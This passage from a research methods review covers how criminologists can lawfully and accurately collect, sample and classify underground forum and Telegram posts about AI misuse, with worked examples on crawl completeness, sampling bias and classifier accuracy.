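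For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 comments from a community that makes such images on 4chan, an anonymous message board. They used the page code to identify 119,418 comments that contained images or videos, without viewing or storing the files. They also found 156 add-on files that adapt AI models to generate pictures of particular celebrities. Counting links to these add-on files is much safer than saving them, because the files can be used to make more images.

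The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, set out an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools that generate child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Medeiros and colleagues' claim that UK law does not deter people who distribute criminal AI tools is therefore too broad. The government later proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can generate such images. A criminologist who saved a model from a forum would not clearly qualify, so a UK team should check which of these provisions are in force before it downloads any model.

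Collecting only text reduces the risk but does not remove it in the UK, where possessing a written guide to sexually abusing children is also an offence. The same bill extended the offence to guides on making child abuse images with AI. An automated scrape could easily pick one up. The law has defences for people with a legitimate reason and for people who had not read the guide and had no reason to suspect what it was. A team that finds one should stop, restrict access to the file and take legal advice.

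### Members' personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart apply to information about people who could reasonably be identified, including through an online name. Public posts are not exempt. A username that appears on several sites, or next to an email address in a leak, is probably personal data. Hughes and colleagues point out that members sometimes publish other people's private details, and that researchers who copy them can still violate those people's privacy.

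The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, usually the university, is responsible for following these rules. It does not always need consent, and public universities often rely on their public task instead. Both laws also let researchers use the data without telling people about the study where telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Researchers must still limit what they collect and remove identifying details where they can.

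Information about crime has extra protection. In the EU, a team generally needs a specific basis in EU or national law to use it, so the rules vary between member states. The UK Data Protection Act expressly covers alleged offences, which would include a forum member's claim to have used a chatbot for fraud. The Act lets researchers use this information in the public interest if they have safeguards, but not to make decisions about particular people or in work likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Counting AI-related posts easily meets these conditions, but identifying a forum's "key actors" so that police can arrest them probably does not.

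Replacing usernames with codes may not take forum data outside data protection law. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's highest court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for every recipient. A university that gets coded posts from an archive might argue that it holds no personal data. That argument is weak if the posts are word for word, because anyone could paste a sentence into a search engine and find the account. UK researchers should also check the law before trying to identify who wrote a coded post, since deliberately identifying people in such data without permission can be an offence.

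### Police requests and duties to report

Police can read public posts themselves, so they are more likely to want what only the researchers have, such as deleted posts, leaked private messages, interview notes or a table that links one person's accounts across several forums. A researcher can usually refuse an informal request, but a promise of confidentiality may not be enough to resist a subpoena or court order.

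A promise of confidentiality doesn't always protect research data from a subpoena. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them secret until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed interviews on behalf of British authorities. The courts rejected the researchers' claim to confidentiality, and the college had to hand over part of the archive.

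Some US researchers can get stronger protection from the National Institutes of Health's Certificates of Confidentiality, which let them refuse to disclose identifiable information in legal proceedings. These certificates mainly cover health-related research. Research funded by the Justice Department has a similar protection, which suits criminologists better. Both protect information about identifiable people in the study, so neither would necessarily cover a researcher's records of their own activity on a forum.

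UK academics have no general privilege against disclosing research material, and police can ask a judge to order them to produce it. German law is less settled. Prosecutors there seized a university researcher's interviews with prisoners about Islamist radicalisation. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the researcher's complaint on procedural grounds, but said the lower court had given too little weight to freedom of research.

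Researchers can protect members best by not keeping identifying information they do not need, since a court cannot make them produce what they no longer have. They need to delete it routinely, because destroying material after a request arrives may be a crime. This is compatible with the Department of Justice's advice to keep records, because a team can document everything its own staff did on a forum without keeping a list of members' real names.

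Most researchers have no legal duty to report every crime they read about. The US Department of Justice recommends but does not require promptly reporting ongoing or impending computer crimes. US federal law punishes people for actively concealing a serious crime, but not for staying silent about it. The UK requires people to report certain information about terrorism. Northern Ireland also requires people to give police information about any offence that carries five years or more in prison, unless they have a reasonable excuse. This includes fraud, so a researcher in Belfast may have to report a fraud that a colleague in London would have no duty to report.

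### The same scrape from three countries

Suppose a university team registers on an open forum under an invented name. It breaks the forum's rule against bots by using one to copy the text of 200,000 posts about AI, with usernames. It then considers paying $50 to see a closed section and adding to its dataset a leaked copy of the forum that includes private messages.

| Step | US | UK | Germany |
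|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the posts | Low risk of federal charges; state law and civil claims remain | Unclear whether the rule against bots makes the access unauthorised; no research defence | Low risk, because the main offence requires getting past a security measure |
| Keep usernames and claims about crimes | No general federal privacy law, but the GDPR may apply if the team monitors people in the EU | Lawful for public-interest research with safeguards | Needs a basis in federal or state law for data on offences |
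| Pay $50 | Possible civil penalty if the recipient is under sanctions, even if the team did not know | Same risk | No liability under EU sanctions rules if the team did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect |
| Add the leaked copy | Depends mostly on the contents and the team's intent | Possible offence, with a defence for academic publication in the public interest | Offence requires intent to enrich or harm someone; exception for lawful professional duties |

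The US team can start most easily, but the UK team has the clearest permission to analyse what members say about their crimes. The German team is fairly safe when it copies the posts but may need more advice about keeping them. For all three teams, the leaked copy adds more legal risk than the original scrape, and a study that only counts public posts about AI does not need the leaked copy.

A joint project cannot choose the most convenient law. If the American team scrapes the posts and sends them to London, the UK team still has to follow UK data protection law. If a researcher in London controls a scraper on an American server, the Computer Misuse Act can still apply, because it covers people who act from the UK as well as computers there.

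## Collecting forum data and checking that it is complete

Once a team has ethical and legal approval, it can scrape the forum's posts itself, get them from a shared archive, or use a leaked database. Each source leaves something out, and the results can be badly wrong if the missing posts differ from the rest.

### Three sources of forum data

| | New scrape | Shared archive | Leaked database |
|---|---|---|---|
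| Contains | Whatever the team's account can see at the time | Posts from many forums, often collected over years | Often the whole site, including private messages, email addresses and IP addresses |
| Omits | Private messages, closed sections, posts that someone deleted before the crawl | Mostly the same, plus any forum the archive does not cover | Everything after the leak, and anything the administrators had already erased |
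| Costs | Weeks of programming, then regular repairs | An application, a legal agreement and some waiting | Little effort to obtain, but the hardest to justify legally and ethically |

A new scrape may be the only option for a forum that opened last month, but it also takes the most work. Drawing on more than four years of copying criminal sites, Turk, Pastrana and Collier (2020) say in *A tight scrape* that researchers without access to existing data would have to spend several weeks designing and running a crawler.

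Leaks are the most complete source, but they go out of date. *Towards Automatic Discovery of Cybercrime Supply Chains* (Bhalerao, Aliapoulios and colleagues, 2018) used a full leaked database of the Russian forum Antichat and a partial scrape of Hack Forums, a large English-language forum. The scrape covered only sellers' posts in the marketplace, but it ran to April 2015, while the leak stopped in June 2010. The leaked copy of Nulled.io stops in May 2016, so it can show members' activity before ChatGPT but not how they used it.

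Bhalerao and colleagues also had newer data from a security company. They left it out because their agreement with the company would have prevented them from sharing it with anyone who wanted to check their results.

### What CrimeBB contains and who can use it

The 2018 version of CrimeBB had about 48 million posts from four forums. By 2025, CrimeBB had more than 129 million from 40 forums, according to Pankow and colleagues. The posts go back to 2002 and are in English, Russian, German, Arabic, Spanish and Vietnamese. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre keeps its Telegram and Discord messages in a separate dataset, CrimeCC.

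Academics have to sign a legal agreement meant to prevent misuse before they can access CrimeBB. The Centre's agreements cover 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries. Some users complained about delays in getting access, and others, especially social scientists, had trouble setting up the raw database files. The Centre has since built a search website, PostCog, where users can look for keywords, filter posts by forum or date, and export the results.

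The archive contains only text. The Centre's crawler, CrimeBot, records that a post had an image or attachment but does not download it. This avoids most of the risk of collecting illegal images but loses evidence. A screenshot of a chatbot's answer may be the best sign that a member really tried a tool, and CrimeBB would show only that there was a picture. Turk and colleagues also saw sellers post their adverts as image banners. If an advert for a dark AI tool exists only as a banner, a keyword search will not find it.

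### How a crawl works and what breaks it

A crawl begins with one full pass of the forum. The crawler logs in if it has to, opens each board, follows the links to every thread and saves the pages. A program called a parser then picks out the username, date and text of each post and puts them in a database. After that, the crawler returns regularly for new posts.

CrimeBot works this way and also keeps the raw pages. If the Centre finds that the parser has been recording the wrong dates, it can correct the parser and run it again, even if the forum has closed. A crawler that returns only for new posts will keep posts that members later delete, but it will miss edits to posts it has already collected.

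Turk and colleagues copied 26 forums and about 300 chat channels. Sixteen of the forums required an account. Some sites let visitors read threads without an account but hid the links or attachments, so a crawler that was not logged in would save incomplete pages. Nine forums had private sections for members who had paid or built up a reputation.

Three forums banned at least one of the team's accounts. Bans were more common when the crawler was reading posts from five or six years earlier, so old posts may be the most likely to be missing from the data. This would be a problem for studies that need a baseline from before ChatGPT.

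Many servers refuse visitors who request too many pages, which slows the crawl. Some show a holding page for a few seconds before the thread loads, and a simple crawler may save that page instead. When a forum updates its software, the layout can change and the parser may stop finding the text. Forums also move to new addresses, close, or reopen under other names. If the crawler keeps visiting the old address, a graph of its results will look as if the members stopped posting.

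Some sites delete old material on a schedule. Dream Market, a dark web market, deleted reviews after 150 days, according to *Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022), a study of how accurately scrapes measure such markets. If buyers left reviews at a steady rate, a team that crawled the market once a year could have collected at most 41% of them.

### The disputed study of Silk Road 2

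An incomplete crawl probably explains why *Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network* (Dolliver, 2015) found so few drugs on Silk Road 2, a dark web drug market that opened in November 2013, a month after the FBI closed the original Silk Road. Dolliver crawled the site in August and September 2014 and found 1,834 items for sale, of which only 348 (19%) were drugs. Dolliver concluded that the new market was much smaller than the original and did not mainly sell drugs. The site's own counters showed far more listings, but Dolliver decided that the administrators had "grossly inflated" the counts.

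Other researchers who copied the site at around the same time found far more drug listings. Aldridge and Décary-Hétu, in *A response to Dolliver's "Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network"*, reported 6,411 in July 2014, about 18 times Dolliver's count. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, found more than 3,200 in each week of September. These two counts differ by a factor of two, perhaps because some of Branwen's crawls were also incomplete, but both are at least nine times Dolliver's.

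Demant, Munksgaard and Branwen (2016), in *A replication and methodological critique*, then applied the same method to a second dataset. They concluded that only a problem with the method could explain such large differences. They found at least 12,259 items of all kinds, so Dolliver's crawl had probably reached about 15% of the site or less.

The crawl seems to have missed drugs more often than other goods. If drugs were 19% of the site, 6,411 drug listings would mean a total of almost 34,000, well over twice the replication's minimum. So the 19% figure was probably wrong too, and Dolliver could not have fixed it by scaling up the total.

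Dolliver had some reason to expect a smaller market. A hack in February 2014 had cost Silk Road 2's users a lot of money, and there were persistent rumours that the police were running the site. Aldridge and Décary-Hétu also acknowledge that their own figures were not public when Dolliver was writing. But the counters were visible at the time, and the two researchers argue that Dolliver should have responded to such a surprising result by crawling the site again or checking some pages by hand.

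Because the replication used different data, it could not show which pages the original crawler had missed. Demant and colleagues ask researchers to share their datasets and to report how many pages they downloaded and what errors occurred.

### Estimating how much is missing

Researchers can rarely compare a scrape with the site's own database. Cuevas and colleagues could do so for Hansa, a dark web market, because Dutch police had seized its database in 2017. The researchers had to analyse it on police premises and, according to the study's *Artifact Appendix*, never stored a copy.

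Researchers' 14 successful scrapes of Hansa together contained 51% of the listings that had ever appeared, 59% of the reviews and 74% of the active sellers. In simulations of a similar market, a single scrape typically captured only 14%, even at one page per second. A single scrape of a forum would probably capture more if it were done late, since most forums leave old threads up.

The Hansa scrapes also missed some goods more than others. They included about 77% of the listings for digital goods but only about 35% of those for cannabis. If a market had equal numbers of each, a count based on scrapes like these would show more than twice as many listings for digital goods. This matters for counting adverts for AI tools, because sellers would probably list them as digital goods.

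Without a seized database, a team can start by looking for gaps in the post numbers. Forum software usually gives each new post the next number, so if the highest number is 1,000,000 and the team has 900,000 posts, 100,000 are unaccounted for. Some of these may be deleted spam or posts on private boards, so the team can try to open a random sample of them. If a page loads, the crawler missed that post.

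Cuevas and colleagues used the same check on the seized database. The database had 312,128 orders, but the highest order number was 589,038, so 47% were missing. Even the police did not have a full record, because older data had disappeared from the site over time.

The second check is to compare the scrape with the forum's own counters, preferably board by board. Forum owners have a reason to exaggerate, and the displayed totals may include hidden boards, so the numbers will rarely match exactly. But if one board is missing 60% of its threads and the others are missing 2%, the crawler probably had trouble with that board.

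Repeat crawls allow an estimate of what both crawls missed. The method comes from wildlife research, where biologists tag the animals they catch, release them and count the tags in the next catch. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of threads in the two crawls and *m* is the number that appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With 8,000 threads in the first crawl, 9,000 in the second and 6,000 in both, the estimated total is 12,000. The two crawls contain 11,000 different threads, so about 1,000 are probably missing from both.

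This formula assumes that the total stays the same between crawls. In simulations by Cuevas and colleagues, its estimates were off by 22% to 36% on average, depending mostly on how often the crawls ran. A more complicated version that allows for growth and deletion was off by only 8% when crawls were frequent and thorough, but by 50% when they were just as frequent and collected few pages. Neither version can detect a board that the team's account can't see, because every crawl will miss it.

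Comparing a scrape with another team's can be falsely reassuring for the same reason. In July 2017, Cuevas and colleagues had 48,330 Hansa listings, and another team had about 51,800. These totals were similar, but each was less than half of the roughly 112,800 listings that, according to the database, sellers had created by then. Sellers had since hidden or deleted some of those listings.

Disagreements between datasets can be more informative. Cuevas and colleagues had 186,893 reviews, while the other team had about 91,900. The other team had probably concentrated on product pages and missed the reviews on sellers' pages.

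About three-quarters of the 99 articles that Hughes and colleagues reviewed used no external data to verify or add to their own.

### How a bad crawl can create a trend in AI talk

Suppose a forum's members start 10,000 threads every month, of which 200 mention AI. Of these, 180 are on a programming board that gets 2,000 threads a month and is visible only to registered members. A team crawls the forum without an account until June, then registers and starts collecting the programming board's new threads in July.

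| | Threads collected per month | Threads that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until June | 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% |
| From July | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

AI talk appears to have risen eightfold, although the members did nothing differently. The total also jumped in July, which is a warning sign. A team that plots the number of threads on each board before searching for AI terms should notice this. It can then collect the programming board's missing older threads or leave that board out of the whole series.

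A late crawl can create a false trend even if it covers every board. Suppose members start 100 AI threads each month, and moderators delete 3% of the remaining threads every month. A team that crawls the forum once, in December 2024, will find about 50 of the AI threads from January 2023 but 97 from November 2024, so interest in AI will seem to have almost doubled.

Reporting AI threads as a share of all threads solves this problem only if moderators delete other threads at the same rate. If they remove adverts for AI tools faster, perhaps because buyers complain about scams, the share will still rise.

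Shared archives can produce the opposite error, a false drop in AI talk, if their forums were last updated on different dates and the newest months include fewer of them. One English-language site supplied 41.7 million of the roughly 89 million posts that Turk and colleagues collected, so a gap in the crawl of that site could cut the monthly total almost in half.

Sometimes the only solution is to discard data. In its published trends on dark web markets, NDARC, an Australian drug research centre, leaves out everything it collected before 20 January 2014 because the early scrapes were irregular. A team studying AI would find this harder if its patchy data were from before November 2022, because discarding them would remove its baseline.

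## Choosing forums and posts that represent the wider community

Even a perfect copy of a forum covers only the people who posted there, but claims about AI misuse usually concern "cybercriminals" or "fraudsters" in general. Representativeness is how closely the people or posts in a study match the group a claim is about. It depends heavily on the sampling frame, the list of forums, threads or members from which researchers draw their sample.

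A forum study can lose people at three points:

1. Some offenders do not use forums.
2. Some forums are not in any archive.
3. Some forum members never post.

Collecting more posts from the same forum does not make a sample more representative of the wider community. Ten million posts from Hack Forums describe that forum more precisely than one million do, but they add no information about people who don't post there.

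### Offenders who do not use forums

Campobasso and colleagues searched 23 forums for 836 aliases of people charged with cybercrime. They found no matching account for 456 of the aliases, and only 25 matched an account whose activity clearly fitted the alleged crime.

Those figures probably understate how many of these people used forums. Some may have posted under names that never appeared in a court document, and others may have used forums outside the set. Administrators also seem to have covered up some of the evidence, since three forums had hidden the profiles of 34 of the aliases and five had removed the posts of 18 accounts. But people who have been caught are not typical offenders, and those who post publicly may be easier to catch.

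Other ways of studying offenders also struggle to get representative samples. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on who commits cybercrime and why. Many of the studies were surveys of students or young people, which mostly pick up minor offences. Police cases are few, especially for technically skilled attackers. One survey contacted 59,009 account holders at services that knock websites offline for a fee, and got at least partial answers from 821 (1.4%). When respondents rated their own skill from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 10 and the next most common was 1.

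Skilled offenders are probably the hardest group to find on forums too. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Zeus, a program for stealing banking details. Forum members discussed how to configure it, but those asking were more likely to be newcomers than experienced, security-conscious criminals. The same is probably true of AI, since a professional group that has built a model into its fraud operation has reason to keep quiet. It therefore makes sense to limit a study's claims from the start, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas did by studying the "cybercrime underground" and leaving out serious organised crime and state hackers.

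### Forums that researchers have not archived

Of the 99 articles that Hughes and colleagues reviewed, 96% covered English-language forums. Researchers also tend to choose forums that earlier papers used, so they know a few sites very well but know little about many newer ones. Reusing forums is reasonable because the data already exist and the results are easier to compare. However, multiple papers about the same forum, such as Hack Forums, should not be counted as independent evidence about cybercrime.

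*Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums* (Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues, 2026) examines what an English-only study would miss. The team collected 18 years of posts from an invitation-only forum where members write in Russian and English. About 80% of the paragraphs were in Russian. The team translated these by machine, used software to group paragraphs with similar meanings into topics, and compared the topics across the two languages. Of the 1,667 Russian topics, 306 had no related English topic. Some were lists of bands or television series, but others included advice on dealing with the Russian police. For one hacking technique, the English text contained a request for help and the Russian text contained the instructions.

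The missing forums may also matter more than their size suggests. Three forums accounted for about 60% of the clear matches that Campobasso and colleagues found, and two of those three restricted who could join. Together they had about 391,000 members, while the largest forum in the study had 5.3 million. The exact share is uncertain because there were only 32 clear matches, but the biggest forums do not necessarily have the most serious offenders.

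Researchers sometimes choose sites based on how easy they are to copy. Medeiros and colleagues left out one 4chan board because the archive sites prohibited automated collection. They stopped collecting in November 2025 when the community they were following moved to a board whose archive was much harder to scrape.

### Members who never post

Most forums have many more registered accounts than active writers. Hoheisel and colleagues and Mischinger and colleagues give figures for two very different forums:

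| | Nulled.io (open) | Russian-English forum (invitation only) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts | About 599,000 | About 85,000 |
| Posted at least once | About 300,000 | About 34,000 |
| Started a thread | About 33,000 | About 25,000 |

(The first figure for Nulled.io counts new registrations during the 17 months that the leak covers.)

At least half of the accounts on both Nulled.io and the invitation-only forum never posted publicly. Among those who did post, about 74% on the invitation-only forum started at least one thread, compared with 11% on Nulled.io. Researchers often analyse only the first post in each thread, which is reasonable for the invitation-only forum but leaves out most of the people who write on Nulled.io.

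Some forum members who start no threads are still active in private. In 2015, 23,968 members of Nulled.io sent private messages, and about half of them started no thread that year. Other members only read, so a scrape won't show whether they copied a jailbreak from a thread and used it.

### Finding Telegram communities by snowball sampling

Sampling frames get harder to build as activity moves from forums to chat. There is no complete list of criminal communities on Telegram, so researchers use snowball sampling. They start with a few communities they already know, called seeds, follow the links that members post to other communities, and repeat the process in those communities.

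Ricaldi, Asanache and Allodi (2026), in *TeleHunt*, built a tool to do this and tested how the starting points affected the result. They used 41 seeds from threads on dark web forums and 45 from TGStat, an open-web index of Telegram communities. The tool works as follows:

1. It collects each community's text messages from the past 30 days and drops any community with fewer than 30.
2. A language model labels each message as criminal or not. If at least 70% are criminal, the whole community counts as criminal.
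3. The tool looks for invite links, usernames and forwarded messages that point to other communities. It keeps those where at least half of the surrounding messages are criminal.
4. It visits the new communities and repeats the process, for three rounds in total.

In two weeks the team found 6,022 Telegram communities and classed 3,471 of them (58%) as criminal. Because the search tool followed the links most likely to lead to crime, this figure can't be used as the share of all Telegram communities that are criminal, or even as the share among those that criminals use.

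The choice of seeds greatly affected how many criminal communities the tool found. When it followed only invite links, it found 1,951 from the open-web seeds and 1,145 from the dark web seeds. The type of link mattered even more, as the tool found 84 from the dark web seeds when it followed only usernames and forwarded messages.

The search was also far from complete. The open-web search that followed invite links found 2,425 new communities and returned to ones it had already found only seven times. A nearly complete search would have kept finding the same communities.

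Fraud tools and cyberattacks were the main subjects of 86% of the criminal communities that Ricaldi and colleagues found on Telegram. This may be because most crime on Telegram is of these kinds, or because people in these trades advertise each other's channels more. Ricaldi and colleagues warn against treating their results as a full picture of the platform. Closed groups are also mostly missing, since communities where an administrator must approve new members made up less than 3.6% of the results in every version of the search.

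The 70% rule creates a further problem for a study of AI misuse. Suppose a channel is mostly for people who enjoy experimenting with chatbots, and a fifth of its messages are about using them for fraud. TeleHunt would not class it as criminal, though it may be one of the best places to see offenders learning to use AI. A team could add seeds from AI channels, but it would then find more talk of AI. The best approach is probably to run separate searches from different kinds of seed and report the share of AI talk in each. The choice of seeds matters less if the shares are similar, but if one is 2% and another is 30%, an average of the two means very little.

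### Which posts to read

Once a team has chosen a forum, it usually has too many posts to read and must take a sample.

In a **simple random sample**, every post has the same chance of selection, so the share of AI posts in the sample is an unbiased estimate of their share on the forum. However, rare subjects hardly appear. If 0.5% of posts describe using AI, a sample of 1,500 will contain about seven or eight of them, and the 95% confidence interval will run from roughly 0.1% to 0.9%. That is enough to show that such posts are rare, but not whether they became twice as common last year.

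In a **time-stratified sample**, the team divides the posts by month or year and samples each period separately. This is useful when a forum has grown or shrunk. Suppose members wrote 600,000 posts in 2021 and 120,000 in 2025. A simple random sample of 1,200 posts would include about 1,000 from 2021 and 200 from 2025. Taking 600 from each year makes the two years easier to compare.

The team then has to correct for this when it estimates the overall share. If 3 of the 600 posts from 2021 mention AI (0.5%) and 30 of the 600 from 2025 do (5%), the share in the sample is 33 out of 1,200, or 2.75%. But there were five times as many posts in 2021, so the right estimate is

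(600,000 × 0.5% + 120,000 × 5%) / 720,000 = 1.25%

Leaving out the correction would more than double the answer.

A **network-based sample** accounts for how active or well connected each writer is. Di Tizio and colleagues developed a version in 2023 to train classifiers, programs that learn from hand-labelled posts and then label the rest. They worked with about 11.3 million Hack Forums posts that an earlier program had identified as offers, requests, exchanges or tutorials.

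The team first scored every member in three ways: by number of posts, by number of different threads, and by how much the member took part in the busiest threads. It gave each post its writer's score and sorted the posts into bands. It then drew two kinds of sample, each with 1,500 posts. A proportional sample matched the forum's share of posts in each band. A uniform sample had an equal number of posts from each band, so it included more from the less common bands.

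The proportional samples made almost no difference. A random sample of 1,500 posts looked a lot like the forum, and the team replaced only 34 to 90 posts to make it match exactly. The uniform sample, which used number of posts as the score, did better. Average recall, the share of the posts in each category that the classifier found, rose from 0.43 to 0.56. Precision, the share of its labels that were correct, stayed at 0.62. With a second type of classifier, recall rose from 0.47 to 0.58 and precision fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

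A uniform sample is better for finding posts but bad for estimating how common something is. About 34% of the posts in the uniform sample were about crime, compared with 31% in the random one, because the team deliberately changed the mix of writers. Anyone using a uniform sample to estimate the share of AI posts would need to correct for that change, as with the two years above.

The most worrying result came from two classifiers whose training samples differed by just 34 posts. Run on all 11.3 million posts, one put 146,054 in the category for breaking into systems and the other put 152,126 there. The totals were only 4% apart, but the classifiers agreed on only two-thirds of the posts that either had put in the category. So a count can look stable even when the posts behind it are quite different. The choice of training sample could matter a lot for a study that goes on to describe the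 content of those posts.

### Counting posts, accounts or people

A simple random sample of posts overrepresents the members who post most. Someone who wrote 1,000 posts is 100 times as likely to have written any given post in the sample as someone who wrote 10. On the part of Hack Forums that Di Tizio and colleagues studied, members with fewer than ten posts wrote about 8% of the posts there.

Suppose 1,010 members of an invented forum write 20,000 posts in a year. Ten of them write 1,000 posts each, which is half of the total, and the other 1,000 write ten posts each. Consider two ways in which they might talk about using AI:

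| | Few heavy users | Many light users |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific members who mention using AI | 4, in 500 posts each | None |
| Other members who mention using AI | 20, in one post each | 200, in one post each |
| Share of posts | 2,020 of 20,000 (10.1%) | 200 of 20,000 (1.0%) |
| Share of members | 24 of 1,010 (2.4%) | 200 of 1,010 (19.8%) |

AI use looks ten times as common in the first case when counted by post, but eight times as common in the second when counted by member. The first case might be four sellers repeating an advert, and the second might be a habit spreading through the forum, so a researcher who reports only one of these numbers could badly mislead people.

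Real data show smaller differences of the same kind. On Nulled.io, the share of thread starters who wrote about crime was higher than the share of first posts about crime. Medeiros and colleagues found that 4.7% of submissions to six Reddit communities mentioned a commercial app for making fake nude images, but 8.9% of users had mentioned one. The share of members also depends on how long the study lasts, because members count after one mention and a longer study gives them more chances to make it.

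Even a count by member is a count of accounts, which don't correspond one to one with people. The 836 aliases that Campobasso and colleagues searched for belonged to 480 people, or about 1.7 each. Different people can also use the same name, so the team compared dates and activity before treating a match as clear. Sellers may run extra accounts, and Medeiros and colleagues suspected that bots wrote some of the Reddit adverts they found. Several people in a criminal business may also share one account.

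Researchers can reduce these errors by merging accounts that share contact details or a distinctive advert, and by checking whether the result changes when they leave out the ten busiest accounts. On some sites they cannot count members. More than 95% of the 4chan comments that Medeiros and colleagues collected were anonymous. Only 391 users gave a name, and ten of them wrote 66% of the named comments.

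### How the choice of community can decide the answer

On a general hacking forum, AI is one subject among many, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas found little sign that it had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. In communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent, AI is the main tool. Medeiros and colleagues studied one long-running series of 4chan threads of this kind between June and November 2025. Their software labelled 40% of the comments as sharing generated content, although it was only moderately accurate at identifying the purpose of a comment.

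Both findings can be true, because Medeiros and colleagues chose communities that focus on AI-generated sexual content. Someone who read only one of the studies might conclude that AI has changed crime very little, from the first, or transformed it, from the second. The data from Medeiros and colleagues are good evidence of which tools people use and how they learn to use them, but can't be used to estimate what share of offenders use AI.

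AI use is also more visible in the image threads than among fraudsters. Fraudsters have little reason to mention their software, but members of the image threads post what they have made, and in some countries posting it is itself the crime. So the two groups probably differ less in how much they use AI than in how much they talk about it.

Communities with the same interest can differ widely. In the second-smallest of the six Reddit communities, 41.5% of submissions mentioned a commercial app, compared with only 2.4% in the largest. Averaging the six percentages gives about 15%, roughly three times the 4.7% found by pooling all submissions. The average gives each community equal weight, while the pooled figure gives larger communities more weight. Six communities are too few to say much about Reddit as a whole.

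The tools discussed on the two sites also differed. Members of the 4chan threads mostly wanted models they could run and adapt themselves, and 30% of their reactions to links to commercial apps were negative. The model they mentioned most often, among those made specifically for creating fake nudes, came up 1,049 times on 4chan but only 18 times in the Reddit data. A team studying only Reddit would have learned almost nothing about that model, though it would have learned a lot about paid apps.

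## Counting and classifying posts about AI

Once a team has chosen its posts, it has to work out which are about AI and what they say about it. It can search for keywords, use software to group the posts by topic, train a classifier, use a language model, or have people read them. Most studies combine several of these methods, because nobody can read millions of posts and software often misclassifies posts that use forum slang.

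### Keyword search

A keyword search flags every post that contains a term from a list. It takes little computing power, and anyone with the same data can repeat it exactly. But it misses posts that use another word or spelling, and it flags posts where the word means something else. "GPT" is a family of AI models, but it can also mean a way of dividing a hard disk on a hacking board, or "get-paid-to" sites, which pay people small sums to fill in surveys, on a money-making board.

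Keyword searches are especially likely to miss replies. If the first post in a thread asks whether ChatGPT can write scam messages, and someone answers "works fine, been using it for months", the answer is better evidence of use than the question but contains no keyword. Collecting whole threads instead of single posts would capture that answer, but also every irrelevant reply in the thread.

### Topic models

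A topic model groups text by meaning without a list of terms, so it can find slang that the researchers did not know. When Mischinger and colleagues used one on their Russian-English forum, it grouped "key logger" with "keyboard log", another name for software that records what someone types. The later step that compared keywords still treated the misspelling "keilogger" as a different word.

Topic models are bad at finding rare subjects. Test runs with the language software the team chose left about 451,000 of 821,263 paragraphs (55%) ungrouped. A group in the final analysis also needed at least 24 paragraphs, so a new use of AI that appeared in only 15 paragraphs could not have formed its own topic.

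*Can We Unmask the Underground?* (2026) grouped forum users rather than posts, and used a language model to name the groups. The model read text from 20 random members of each group and suggested a name. The researchers repeated this five times per group, and one evaluator checked whether the names fitted the main theme. If a tenth of a group talked about AI, a name based on the main theme would not reveal it. With only one evaluator, it is also unknown whether a second person would have agreed.

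### Trained classifiers

Researchers usually judge a trained classifier by its precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) and its recall (the share of all items that should be flagged that it did flag).

*Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums* (Caines, Pastrana and colleagues, 2018) includes a comparison of a classifier's labels with 2,610 labels that people had given to posts from Hack Forums:

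| Type of post | Hand labels | Classifier's labels | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 1,765 | 2,117 | 1,699 | 80% | 96% |
| Request for information | 544 | 371 | 247 | 67% | 45% |
| Offer of goods or services | 165 | 119 | 91 | 76% | 55% |
| Request for goods or services | 80 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| Tutorial | 25 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Social | 17 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 6% |
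| Exchange | 14 | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

The classifier was right 78% of the time, but calling every post a comment would have been right 68% of the time. It found none of the tutorials, which overall accuracy does not show. For a study of how members teach each other to use AI, tutorials would matter more than almost anything else in the table.

According to Pankow and colleagues, ordinary language-processing software does poorly on forum posts because they are short and full of jargon, slang and deliberate obfuscation. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre therefore built its own classifiers for CrimeBB, which label each post's type, intent, addressee and type of crime. AI is not among the categories the Centre describes, so researchers still have to find the AI posts themselves.

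Using a ready-made safety filter to find AI misuse would probably produce an overcount. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, decided against one such filter, Llama Guard 3, because it classed most talk of hacking as unsafe. On a hacking forum, it would flag much of the site.

### Language models as coders

Language models can label posts from written instructions, with few or no examples. Hoheisel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the first posts on Nulled.io into benign, grey, crime-related and unclear. To test the model, four researchers labelled 100 posts by hand and met several times to settle their larger disagreements. The model was 83% accurate, but with only 100 posts, the true figure could plausibly be between 74% and 89%.

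The team also ran another 100 threads through the model ten times, and two runs agreed on 95% of the labels on average. The model was more consistent than it was accurate, so a team that checks only for consistency will miss any mistake the model makes every time. The much stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-4.1 may do better, but a team would need hand-labelled posts from its own forum to find out.

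In *Lost in Translation*, Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues (2025) tested language models on forum posts in Arabic, German, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. GPT-4 was the most reliable of four translators, and classifiers did as well on translated posts as on the originals. But the language models labelled posts worse than people did, and when the team trained an ordinary classifier on the models' labels, the errors carried over into its results.

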